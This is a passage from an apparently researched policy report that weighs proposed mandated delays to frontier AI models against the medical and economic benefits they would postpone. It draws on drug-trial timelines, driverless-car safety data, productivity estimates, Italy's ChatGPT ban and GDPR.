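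Amodei's plan also allows delays with no fixed length. Besides the speed limit, he wants the government to be able to block the release, internal use or training of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given the current science of risk assessment. An estimate that the plan would delay models by two to five months includes only the speed limit, not the power to block.

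### Delays that companies have chosen

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed its own models. It adopted its 14-day wait as an experiment, and it moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the later start, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

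The 14-day wait may set AI progress back more than the six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI comes to automate AI research and then most other work, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

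These delays show that a leading company can put off its own work by a few weeks when it chooses the timing, but they are weak evidence of how much longer it could wait. Anthropic's 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, and The Straits Times links the difference to investor pressure to keep up in the race. The company may be unable to afford a longer wait, or it may just be unwilling to wait longer while its rivals do not. It would probably lose fewer customers per week of delay if a mandate bound its rivals too.

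The stock market's reaction is inconclusive. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the delays, but were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delays too small to matter, or they may have been reacting to other news. In any case, a share price reflects what the company's owners expect to gain or lose, and leaves out most of what patients and customers lose by waiting.

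### How much time would be enough?

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would not provide that much time, since a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about four months. A 15% cap on research computing might provide a year, but Dean and Larsen say that even this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

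Lifland expects that a slowdown would have to last many years, because he thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI pursue the goals people intend. A slowdown that long would outlast America's lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

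Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how quickly safety research can advance. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Lifland has already allowed for companies using AI to speed up safety research, and calls their plans for doing so nebulous. Both are giving their judgement, since no one can measure how long an unsolved problem will take. A delay of a year or two could bring a large gain in safety if Amodei is right. If Lifland is right, mandates with shorter delays leave most of the danger in place, and a delay long enough to remove it would hold back AI's benefits for many years.

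The table compares the proposals with existing rules and voluntary delays. All estimates in months, weeks or days come from the AI Futures Project or its model.

| Mechanism | Calendar delay | Modelled delay to capabilities | Is there an end date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws and the EU AI Act | None before release, unless the European Commission intervenes | No estimate | No wait to end |
| Voluntary US government review | Up to 30 days | No estimate | Yes, but informal holds have no published limit |
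| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days after each frontier model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | Yes, for each model |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | 2 to 3 days | No, the company may extend it |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work | Yes, unless an agency lengthens it |
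| 15% cap on research computing | None for a finished model | About a year | None set |
| Pachocki's limits on perplexity | Until understanding and monitoring of AI reach a milestone | Depends on the milestone, with some catching up afterwards | No |
| Safety-case mandate | Until auditors accept the case | From almost nothing to many years | No |

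## How much medical benefit would a delay forgo?

If an AI system could prevent nearly all of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, each day of delay would lead to about that many deaths. Delaying the next few frontier models would almost certainly lead to far fewer, because those models are unlikely to cure most of what kills people and researchers can keep using existing ones. Delay would probably still lead to some deaths, though, and the need for long clinical trials makes it only somewhat less harmful, by less than people often suppose.

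### The daily death toll

The claim is older than Bostrom's paper. The blog Planned Obsolescence discussed a version with 150,000 deaths a day, and its author took the objection seriously but still wanted AI to develop much more slowly. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in Merion West, expects AI to make people immortal and concludes that each month of delay "costs 5 million lives", or roughly 170,000 a day.

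Estimates of the forgone benefit are largest for superintelligence. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die during the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day waiting period.

The figure of 21 million is right only if the system would find a way to prevent nearly every death, its treatments would reach everyone at once, and existing models could do none of the work during the wait. Bostrom himself thinks systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to cut death rates soon, because many new medicines must go through long trials and then take more time to reach most of the world.

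Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a different objection in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence were safe, but they expect superintelligence to kill those same people. Their objection concerns the net effect of a delay and leaves open how much medical benefit it would forgo.

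### Can AI find the cures?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but he still wants to slow AI development. So far there is little clinical evidence for or against his forecast. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs.

Several such drugs are in trials. Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 trials check up to several hundred patients for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. The table lists three of the most advanced candidates, from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

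| Drug and disease | What AI contributed | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulation assessed over 13,000 compounds | In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin at 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | Generative AI found the target and designed the molecule | In 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
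| GB-0895, for severe asthma | AI optimised an antibody | No Phase 3 results yet | Results of two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people, in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results but the weakest claim to be an AI discovery. Its makers targeted a known protein, and the head of research at Nimbus, which found the drug, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Rentosertib is a better test because AI chose the target as well, but its early trial was small and short. The Phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients for a year each.

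Other candidates have disappointed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the company Recursion found its drug for a neurovascular condition safe but had little evidence that it worked. Bilodeau also notes that AI drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but this advantage may not last, because success in Phase 1 mainly means that people can tolerate the molecule.

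*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender, called the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". One of his co-authors explains why in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026). The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate across drug development, and found that raising the success rate around Phase II would help most. Much AI work focuses on an earlier step, finding molecules that bind to a chosen protein, because researchers have plenty of data for it. Databases already list more than a million such molecules, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

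Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, thinks drug development is held back by a shortage of knowledge about which biological mechanisms cause disease. Shaywitz reports her finding that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. A model that picked better targets could help a great deal with that shortage, but designing molecules faster does little about it.

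Greater intelligence might not be enough to find those targets. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from a huge public collection of shapes that biologists had measured over decades. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that no similar collection exists for cancer. Researchers still have to grow cells and animals and watch what happens. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so they cannot follow the same cell as a tumour evolves.

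The record so far is weak evidence about the newest models, however. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and rentosertib also comes from much earlier AI than today's. Even if a 2026 model found an excellent drug, Phase 3 results would probably not appear until the 2030s. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, are right that opponents of a slowdown have promised more than they can show, but it is too early to conclude that AI will never produce the promised medicines.

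### How long would patients wait?

OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the median clinical development time for an innovative drug at 8.3 years, and the full path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. Of the drugs that enter Phase 1, 7.9% are approved. Schiller testified to the Senate's health committee that it takes an average of nine years to get from the start of Phase 1 to an application for approval.

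FDA review takes up little of the time needed to develop a drug. OpenAI reports that the FDA has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 months since 1992, while clinical trials have grown longer. Abolishing the review would therefore save less than a year per drug.

AI could shorten the trials somewhat. OpenAI cites an estimate that better trial design, patient selection and monitoring could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. A 20% cut would shorten that phase from 8.3 years to about 6.6. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, expects AI to help with statistics and regulatory paperwork but doubts that it will do much for the slow work of enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

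Part of a clinical trial's length is hard to cut because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. A trial measuring whether people stay in remission for five years takes at least five years. Amodei has called for faster approval of high-quality drugs because he expects AI to produce many that work very well. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies in Transformer that making a drug more likely to work doesn't make it faster to prove that it works. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that researchers learn about the disease from trials, so a drug that was almost certain to work would still need them.

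Both Amodei and Teslo want better endpoints, meaning the results used to judge a drug in a trial. If a blood test reliably predicted survival, researchers could use it instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But showing that it does requires trials that measure both the test result and survival. Shaywitz worked on this problem at the drug company Merck and found that even his colleagues needed a great deal of evidence before they would act on such a test, and regulators ask for more than his colleagues did.

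Some trials may also be unnecessary. *AI in Medicine* (2026), an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, recommends that regulators distinguish a necessary trial from "a ritual one" and check any model used in approvals against what happens to real patients. Such reforms could save patients more time than they would lose to a short AI delay, and governments could adopt them with or without an assurance mandate.

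At the current median pace, a drug would have to enter Phase 1 by about 2028 to reach patients by 2036, the end of Amodei's ten years. His forecast can therefore hold only if trials become much faster or a great many successful candidates enter them very soon.

### Does a delay at the start reach patients?

A drug that takes 12 years to develop will still finish three months late if its development starts three months late and nothing else changes. Long trials postpone the deaths caused by the delay without reducing their number.

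The medical benefit forgone depends on pass-through, the share of a delay to the model that becomes a delay for patients. Access to older models can reduce pass-through, as it does for AI research during a waiting period. If the new model would let researchers find drug candidates 1.5 times as fast as the old one, a three-month delay would put them one month behind, because they could do two months' worth of the new model's work with the old one.

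Queues can further reduce the benefit forgone. If trial sites, patients or money are already too scarce to test every promising drug, a candidate discovered three months late may enter trials on the same day it would have anyway. An exceptional candidate would skip the queue, though, so a delay in discovering it would also delay its trials.

Now suppose the new model would eventually lead to treatments that prevent 1,000 deaths a day, or about 0.6% of all deaths. The table shows how much medical benefit a three-month delay would forgo in this case and in the case of a cure for everything.

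| Assumption | Delay for patients | Deaths, if treatments prevent 1,000 a day | Deaths, if they prevent all 170,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass-through | 3 months | 91,000 | 15.5 million |
| Researchers use the older model | 1 month | 30,000 | 5.2 million |
| Trial capacity decides when drugs arrive | None | None | None |

The 1,000 is an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the true number for any model. For a model that mostly designs molecules, pass-through is probably low, since drug companies already have plenty of molecules. It would be higher for a model that found new causes of disease, because older models could not easily replace it. For superintelligence it might be nearly complete, although a system that capable might also find ways to shorten trials.

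These figures assume that only one model is late. The cost is higher if a delay to training pushes back later models too.

Better diagnosis could help patients without waiting for drug trials. An opinion article in The Fulcrum argues that language models could help reduce diagnostic errors, which it says kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year, or about 200,000 every three months. If a new model prevented 1% of these cases that existing models would not prevent, and doctors adopted it immediately, a three-month delay would leave about 2,000 more people dead or permanently disabled. Hospitals could get most of the benefit sooner by making better use of the models they already have, and a mandate on new models need not stop them from doing so.

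Much of the current use of AI in biology also looks easy to replace. OpenAI reports that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, and that roughly three quarters of them use it to find, summarise and compare research papers. An older model can do much of that work.

Some people with a personal stake in a cure do not want AI to move as fast as possible. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley AI professor quoted in Transformer, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She would wait "a little longer for a cure" if that allowed a more careful approach to AI. Amodei, who also wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

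### What slow drug approval has cost

Medicine has long had a rule much like an assurance mandate. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside America, Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it.

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 US drug amendments. He calculated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. William Wardell's *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) found that, of the drugs both countries eventually got, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first, a pattern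 that became known as the drug lag.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too, so Peltzman was probably blaming the law for some losses that would have happened anyway. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from the wider decline. They found that drug research had become less productive in Britain as well, but much more so in America. The law therefore probably caused part of the decline, though less than a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 suggests.

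The evidence on the speed of review is better. From 1992, drug makers paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe. Even on the least favourable of these figures, faster review saved more years of life than it lost.

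This research supports what the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* calls the "invisible graveyard" argument, that people who slow down a cure are in effect letting patients die. But the research measures delays to finished drugs, which patients could have taken the next day, so any delay to the drug delays treatment by the same amount. A frontier model is a research tool that might lead to a drug years later, if at all. The harm from a bad approval also differs. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it before the regulator withdraws it, so Philipson and colleagues could put an upper limit on the loss. No one can set a similar limit for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

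### Driverless cars

Outside medicine, the best measurements of the lives and injuries at stake come from driverless cars. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to that June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The company did the analysis itself, but the sample is large. Brian Williamson, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites an earlier comparison that implies a reduction of about 85%.

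*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017), compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly every simulated scenario, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

The result depends partly on the kind of harm involved. Self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers still crash, but each crash hurts a few people, and engineers can improve the cars between crashes. If a single failure of a system could kill millions, being slightly safer than the alternative on an average day would not be enough to justify releasing it early.

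Even if driverless cars should go ahead quickly, a mandate on frontier models would not necessarily delay them. Waymo's cars rely on a system built for driving, not on a general-purpose model. Car makers that build on a frontier model could lose some improvements while they wait for the next model, but their existing cars would keep running. Legislators could still delay driverless cars by accident if they defined "frontier model" too broadly.

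Williamson says the EU AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI will delay life-saving products. He argues that existing safety standards should apply whether or not a product uses AI, and notes that drug makers must run clinical trials however they find a drug. That is a reasonable objection to a second layer of rules on AI medicines and cars. It is a weaker objection to a mandate on frontier models, because neither drug trials nor road safety rules test whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

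### Do the costs of regulation kill people?

A mandate might also cause deaths by making people poorer. In *Important question*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that people who lose income spend less on staying healthy and safe, so any expensive rule causes some deaths. It estimates one extra death for roughly every $75 million of lost income, though it says estimates vary. By that estimate, a rule costing $1 billion would cause about 13 deaths, and a rule costing more than $75 million per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevents.

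The institute then gives the example of a rule that costs $1 billion at once and saves 50 lives five years later. It assumes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have been invested at 7% a year, and that the income loss needed to cause one death rises by 2% a year as society grows richer. The lost income keeps growing, and the institute says the deaths it causes exceed the 50 lives saved after about ten years. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives 19 deaths after ten years, and the total reaches 50 only around year 33.

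It is reasonable to think that lost income can harm health, but the $75 million figure fits frontier AI poorly. A poor family that loses income may put off seeing a doctor, whereas a shareholder in an AI company who loses the same amount probably will not. Some assurance spending also becomes income for testers and auditors.

Even if we accept the figure, compliance spending would cause far fewer deaths than delay. Safety tests costing $100 million per model would cause between one and two deaths per model. The six-month delay that forgoes $60 billion of benefit would cause 800, if all of that benefit were income. If the $60 billion already includes the value of better health, adding these deaths would count some of the loss twice. A mandate would offset 800 deaths if it reduced the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.08 percentage points.

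## How much economic benefit would a delay forgo?

If AI adds one percentage point to annual US growth, a three-month delay in AI progress costs about $75 billion a year for as long as the economy stays three months behind. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put AI's contribution between a tenth of a point and a little over one point, which implies a cost of roughly $8 billion to $100 billion a year. The cost could pass $1 trillion a year if AI makes growth itself accelerate. Delaying only the release of a finished model should cost far less, because the next model can still be released on time and most firms make little use of existing models.

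### Catching up or staying behind

Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to the growth of a $30 trillion economy, and a mandate halts that extra growth for three months while other growth continues. By the end of the halt, output is a quarter of a percent lower than it would have been, a shortfall of $75 billion a year. The total cost depends mostly on what happens to output after the halt.

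If output returns to its original path at once, the loss is a one-time sum of about $9 billion. That is three months at an average annual rate of $37.5 billion, since the shortfall rose steadily from zero to an annual rate of $75 billion. If firms need another year to close the gap, they lose about $37.5 billion more. Output is likely to recover in one of these ways if only release is delayed.

If the delay pushes back every later model too, the economy stays three months behind. Each later year then loses about:

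**AI's addition to annual growth × length of the lag × annual output**

The loss is 0.01 × 0.25 × $30 trillion, or $75 billion in the first year. It stays at a quarter of a percent of output, so if the economy grows by 3% a year, it totals about $860 billion over ten years. Anyone who multiplies a monthly loss by a number of months should therefore count the months the lag lasts, which may be far more than the months of waiting.

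A one-year lag would cost $300 billion a year on the same assumptions. Dean and Larsen expect a lag of that length from their 15% cap on research computing.

Even a lasting lag stops costing money if AI's boost to growth eventually ends. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for ten years and then nothing. An economy that starts on time ends up about 10% larger, and one that starts three months late reaches the same level three months later. The total loss is three months of the eventual gain, or $750 billion if that gain is worth $3 trillion a year.

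### How much growth does AI add?

Most estimates concern productivity rather than total output. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity is output from a given amount of labour and capital. A rise in total factor productivity usually raises output by somewhat more, because firms respond by investing more.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate is at the low end. According to the Canadian bank BMO, the office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports the OECD's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year if firms adopt AI slowly, and up to 1.3 points if they adopt it quickly and AI becomes more capable.

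*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projected gains for 65 American industries separately, then combined them, allowing for how industries affect each other. It estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year. The same economists produced earlier OECD figures, so this result does not independently support the OECD's range. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors worked from recent trends in investment in software, data and other intangible assets. Their central estimate, according to a talk summary from the research institute MS2Discovery, is up to 1 point a year in America and about 0.3 in Europe.

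In November 2025 Anthropic estimated, from the time its model Claude appears to save users, a gain in labour productivity of 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points when Anthropic later allowed for tasks on which Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. BMO points out that the company has an interest in optimistic figures.

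Anthropic's own economists have since used more cautious inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper. The paper notes that Claude conversations suggested people did a task about five times as fast with AI, but it starts from the lower figures suggested by field trials and leading firms, about 1.35 to 1.6 times as fast.

The table shows the annual cost of a three-month lag in a $30 trillion economy under each estimate, assuming that each gain raises output growth one for one.

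| Estimate | Basis | Points added per year | Annual cost of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Assumption for the next decade | 0.1 | $8 billion |
| OECD, slow adoption | Scenario | 0.2–0.4 | $15–30 billion |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Model of 65 industries | Up to 0.9 | Up to $68 billion |
| Haskel and co-authors | Trends in intangible investment | Up to 1.0 | Up to $75 billion |
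| Anthropic, revised | Time saved in Claude conversations | 0.7–1.2 | $53–90 billion |
| OECD, fast adoption | Scenario | Up to 1.3 | Up to $98 billion |

Economists have disagreed widely for years about how much AI will raise productivity, often while using the same method. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares a low 2024 forecast by Daron Acemoglu with a high one from the same year by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of work AI could do by the fraction of that work worth automating and the cost saving on each task. If AI could do 30% of work, a fifth of that was worth automating, and costs fell by 30%, the gain would be 1.8% over a decade. If half was worth automating, the gain would be 4.5%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether firms will find AI worth using, which a delay to new models would only partly affect.

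### What the productivity data show

American productivity has been growing faster. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), though single quarters are volatile. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson considers a lasting rise in annual growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. After a decade, that would make output per person 7% higher than otherwise. Growth of 2.2% would still be slower than the nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004.

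If AI had caused that whole rise of 0.7 points, a three-month lag would cost about $53 billion a year, but AI probably caused much less of the rise. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a few industries account for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall change.

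Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing that AI already materially affects the official figures. They attribute half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software products and software research. But most of that period preceded ChatGPT, and a mandate on frontier models would not apply to most software. Their result is evidence that software matters to growth, but weaker evidence that delaying a frontier model by a few months would be expensive.

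AI could still have a large effect later. Syverson thinks that the longer the faster growth lasts, the more plausible AI becomes as its cause. The official figures also miss some benefits, such as the time people save by using AI at home.

### If growth itself accelerates

A three-month delay costs more when AI is adding to output faster. Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios for 2030, in which AI takes over a growing share of office and professional work. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year. The table applies their growth rates to an economy that would be worth $30 trillion without AI.

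| Scenario for 2030 | Output compared with no AI | Annual growth | Annual cost of a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | $30 billion |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | $280 billion |
| Extreme | 32.4% higher | 15.4% | $1.3 trillion |

The authors give no probabilities for these scenarios and say they are not predictions. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario.

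Little of the forgone income would have gone to workers. In the substantial scenario, AI raises total labour income by 1.4% and capital income by 18.9%, so owners of capital receive about 90% of the gain. In the extreme scenario, they receive nearly all of it, and unemployment reaches 11.9%. A delay would postpone those job losses as well as the extra output. But if it only makes the same changes happen three months later, workers get that much more time to prepare and then face change at the same pace.

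Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. At those rates, a three-month lag would cost roughly $150 billion to $225 billion a year. They accept that explosive growth is possible in standard theory, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits growth. But AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, and someone would have to be able to buy the output. Moll and Imas add that AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. A mandate that prevented such incidents would therefore protect some of the growth it delayed.

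Other economists stress "weak links", the tasks that remain slow and hold back everything that depends on them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which weak links limit growth, and one in which growth still explodes if automation advances fast enough. The model by Korinek and colleagues cannot produce such an explosion. It leaves out some of the ways AI research could speed up further automation, so they think their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably too low.

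Moll and Imas quote an Anthropic researcher who suggests planning for an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. If it doubled every year, a three-month lag would leave output 16% lower, a loss of $4.8 trillion a year in an economy that would otherwise produce $30 trillion. That loss would double every year, but people would still reach any given level of income only three months late.

### What a delay leaves in place

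All these figures assume that delaying frontier models by three months would delay AI's whole contribution to growth by three months. That assumption is probably wrong, because much of the contribution comes from firms putting existing models to use. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

The scenarios show how much adoption matters. In the modest scenario, AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks in 2030 and people use it for a fifth of those, or 4% of all tasks. In the substantial scenario, it can do 30% and people use it for two fifths of those, or 12% of all tasks. The share would also be 12% if AI could do only 20% of tasks but people used it for three fifths of them. Wider use of a weaker model can therefore make up for the lack of a stronger one, though the stronger model may save more time on each task.

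AI would also keep getting cheaper to use. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. At a constant price for computing, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $33 in a year and $11 in two. A wait before release would barely affect this trend, but a cap on research computing could slow it, because developers find more efficient methods by running experiments.

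If half of AI's contribution to growth came from wider and cheaper use of existing models, a delay that would otherwise cost $75 billion a year would cost about $37.5 billion. Nobody has measured this share. It probably falls as a delay gets longer, since firms eventually run out of new uses for existing models.

### What are a model's first months worth?

A delay can lose more than the value a new model would have produced in its first months, which is small when customers adopt it slowly. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year more than its predecessor once every interested customer uses it, customers adopt it at a steady rate over a year, and a better model then replaces it. It produces $10 billion of extra value in that year, of which only about $0.6 billion comes in the first three months.

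Suppose the release is three months late but the successor still arrives on time. If customers start adopting only when the model is released, the delay also leaves fewer of them using it in every later month, and the loss is about $4.4 billion, or 44% of the year's value. If they adopt the older model in the meantime and can switch to the new one the day it is released, the loss is only the original $0.6 billion, or 6%.

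Businesses that already have AI in their products can probably switch to a new model quickly, so if its release is delayed, they would mainly lose its benefits for the months they wait. The loss is larger for a model that does work its predecessor could not do at all, because customers have no reason to start preparing with the older one.

### The Italian ban

Evidence from actual interruptions is scarce. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 professional users of the coding site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

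That figure measures only the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation published a new software release on a given day. That chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and the study found no effect on users who listed no affiliation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which reached a different result. They used data on over 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared how activity changed in Italy and in the other countries between the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, but users became about a third less likely to close an issue (resolve a reported bug or task).

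Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The authors suggest that beginners may have struggled to spot the chatbot's mistakes or been distracted by it. But the authors judged experience by the age of users' GitHub accounts, which is a rough guide.

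Italy's ban is weak evidence about the cost of waiting for a new model in 2026, because it took away a tool that people already used, whereas an assurance mandate would usually leave existing tools alone. The ban was also easy to avoid, since Italians could disguise their location or use GitHub's coding assistant, which still worked. The study therefore treats its results as a lower bound. Today's models are also far better at programming, so losing them would probably do more harm. The study is more relevant to a regulator that withdraws a model after release, because users then lose something they have built into their work.

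### Late launches and privacy law in Europe

Late releases in the European Union are closer to the delay that a mandate would cause. Apple, for example, released Apple Intelligence on iPhones there about five months after the American launch, and blamed the EU's competition rules. The Cato Institute says the AI Act is already dissuading leading developers from launching products in Europe, but does not estimate what Europeans have lost. At Haskel's figure of 0.3 points a year, a three-month lag across all AI would cost Europe about $7.5 billion a year for every $10 trillion of output. A few late products would cost much less, particularly where Europeans could use a competing product.

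Critics of AI rules also cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the entry of new apps fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Janßen and colleagues also modelled the market with and without the law, and estimated that the law reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

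A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of GDPR. The study had no control group of unaffected apps, so something else that happened around May 2018 could explain part of the fall.

Even if the estimates are right, they measure the cost of complying with a permanent rule rather than the cost of a delay. GDPR did not make developers wait for approval, and losing an app entirely is different from getting it three months late. The study also covers a market full of small developers, who can least afford lawyers, while only a few large companies build frontier models.

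GDPR would be a better guide to a mandate that also covered the many businesses that build on frontier models. The Cato Institute warns that requiring approval whenever someone alters a model or puts it to a new use would slow advanced manufacturing and raise its costs. A mandate limited to frontier developers would avoid most of that burden.

The evidence on investment is weaker still. The Cato Institute blames Europe's approach to regulation, including GDPR, for its smaller technology sector, and notes that American startups attracted 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. A comparison from a single year cannot separate the effect of GDPR from differences that existed before it, such as America's larger pool of venture investors.

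## Would delay move AI development to less careful developers?

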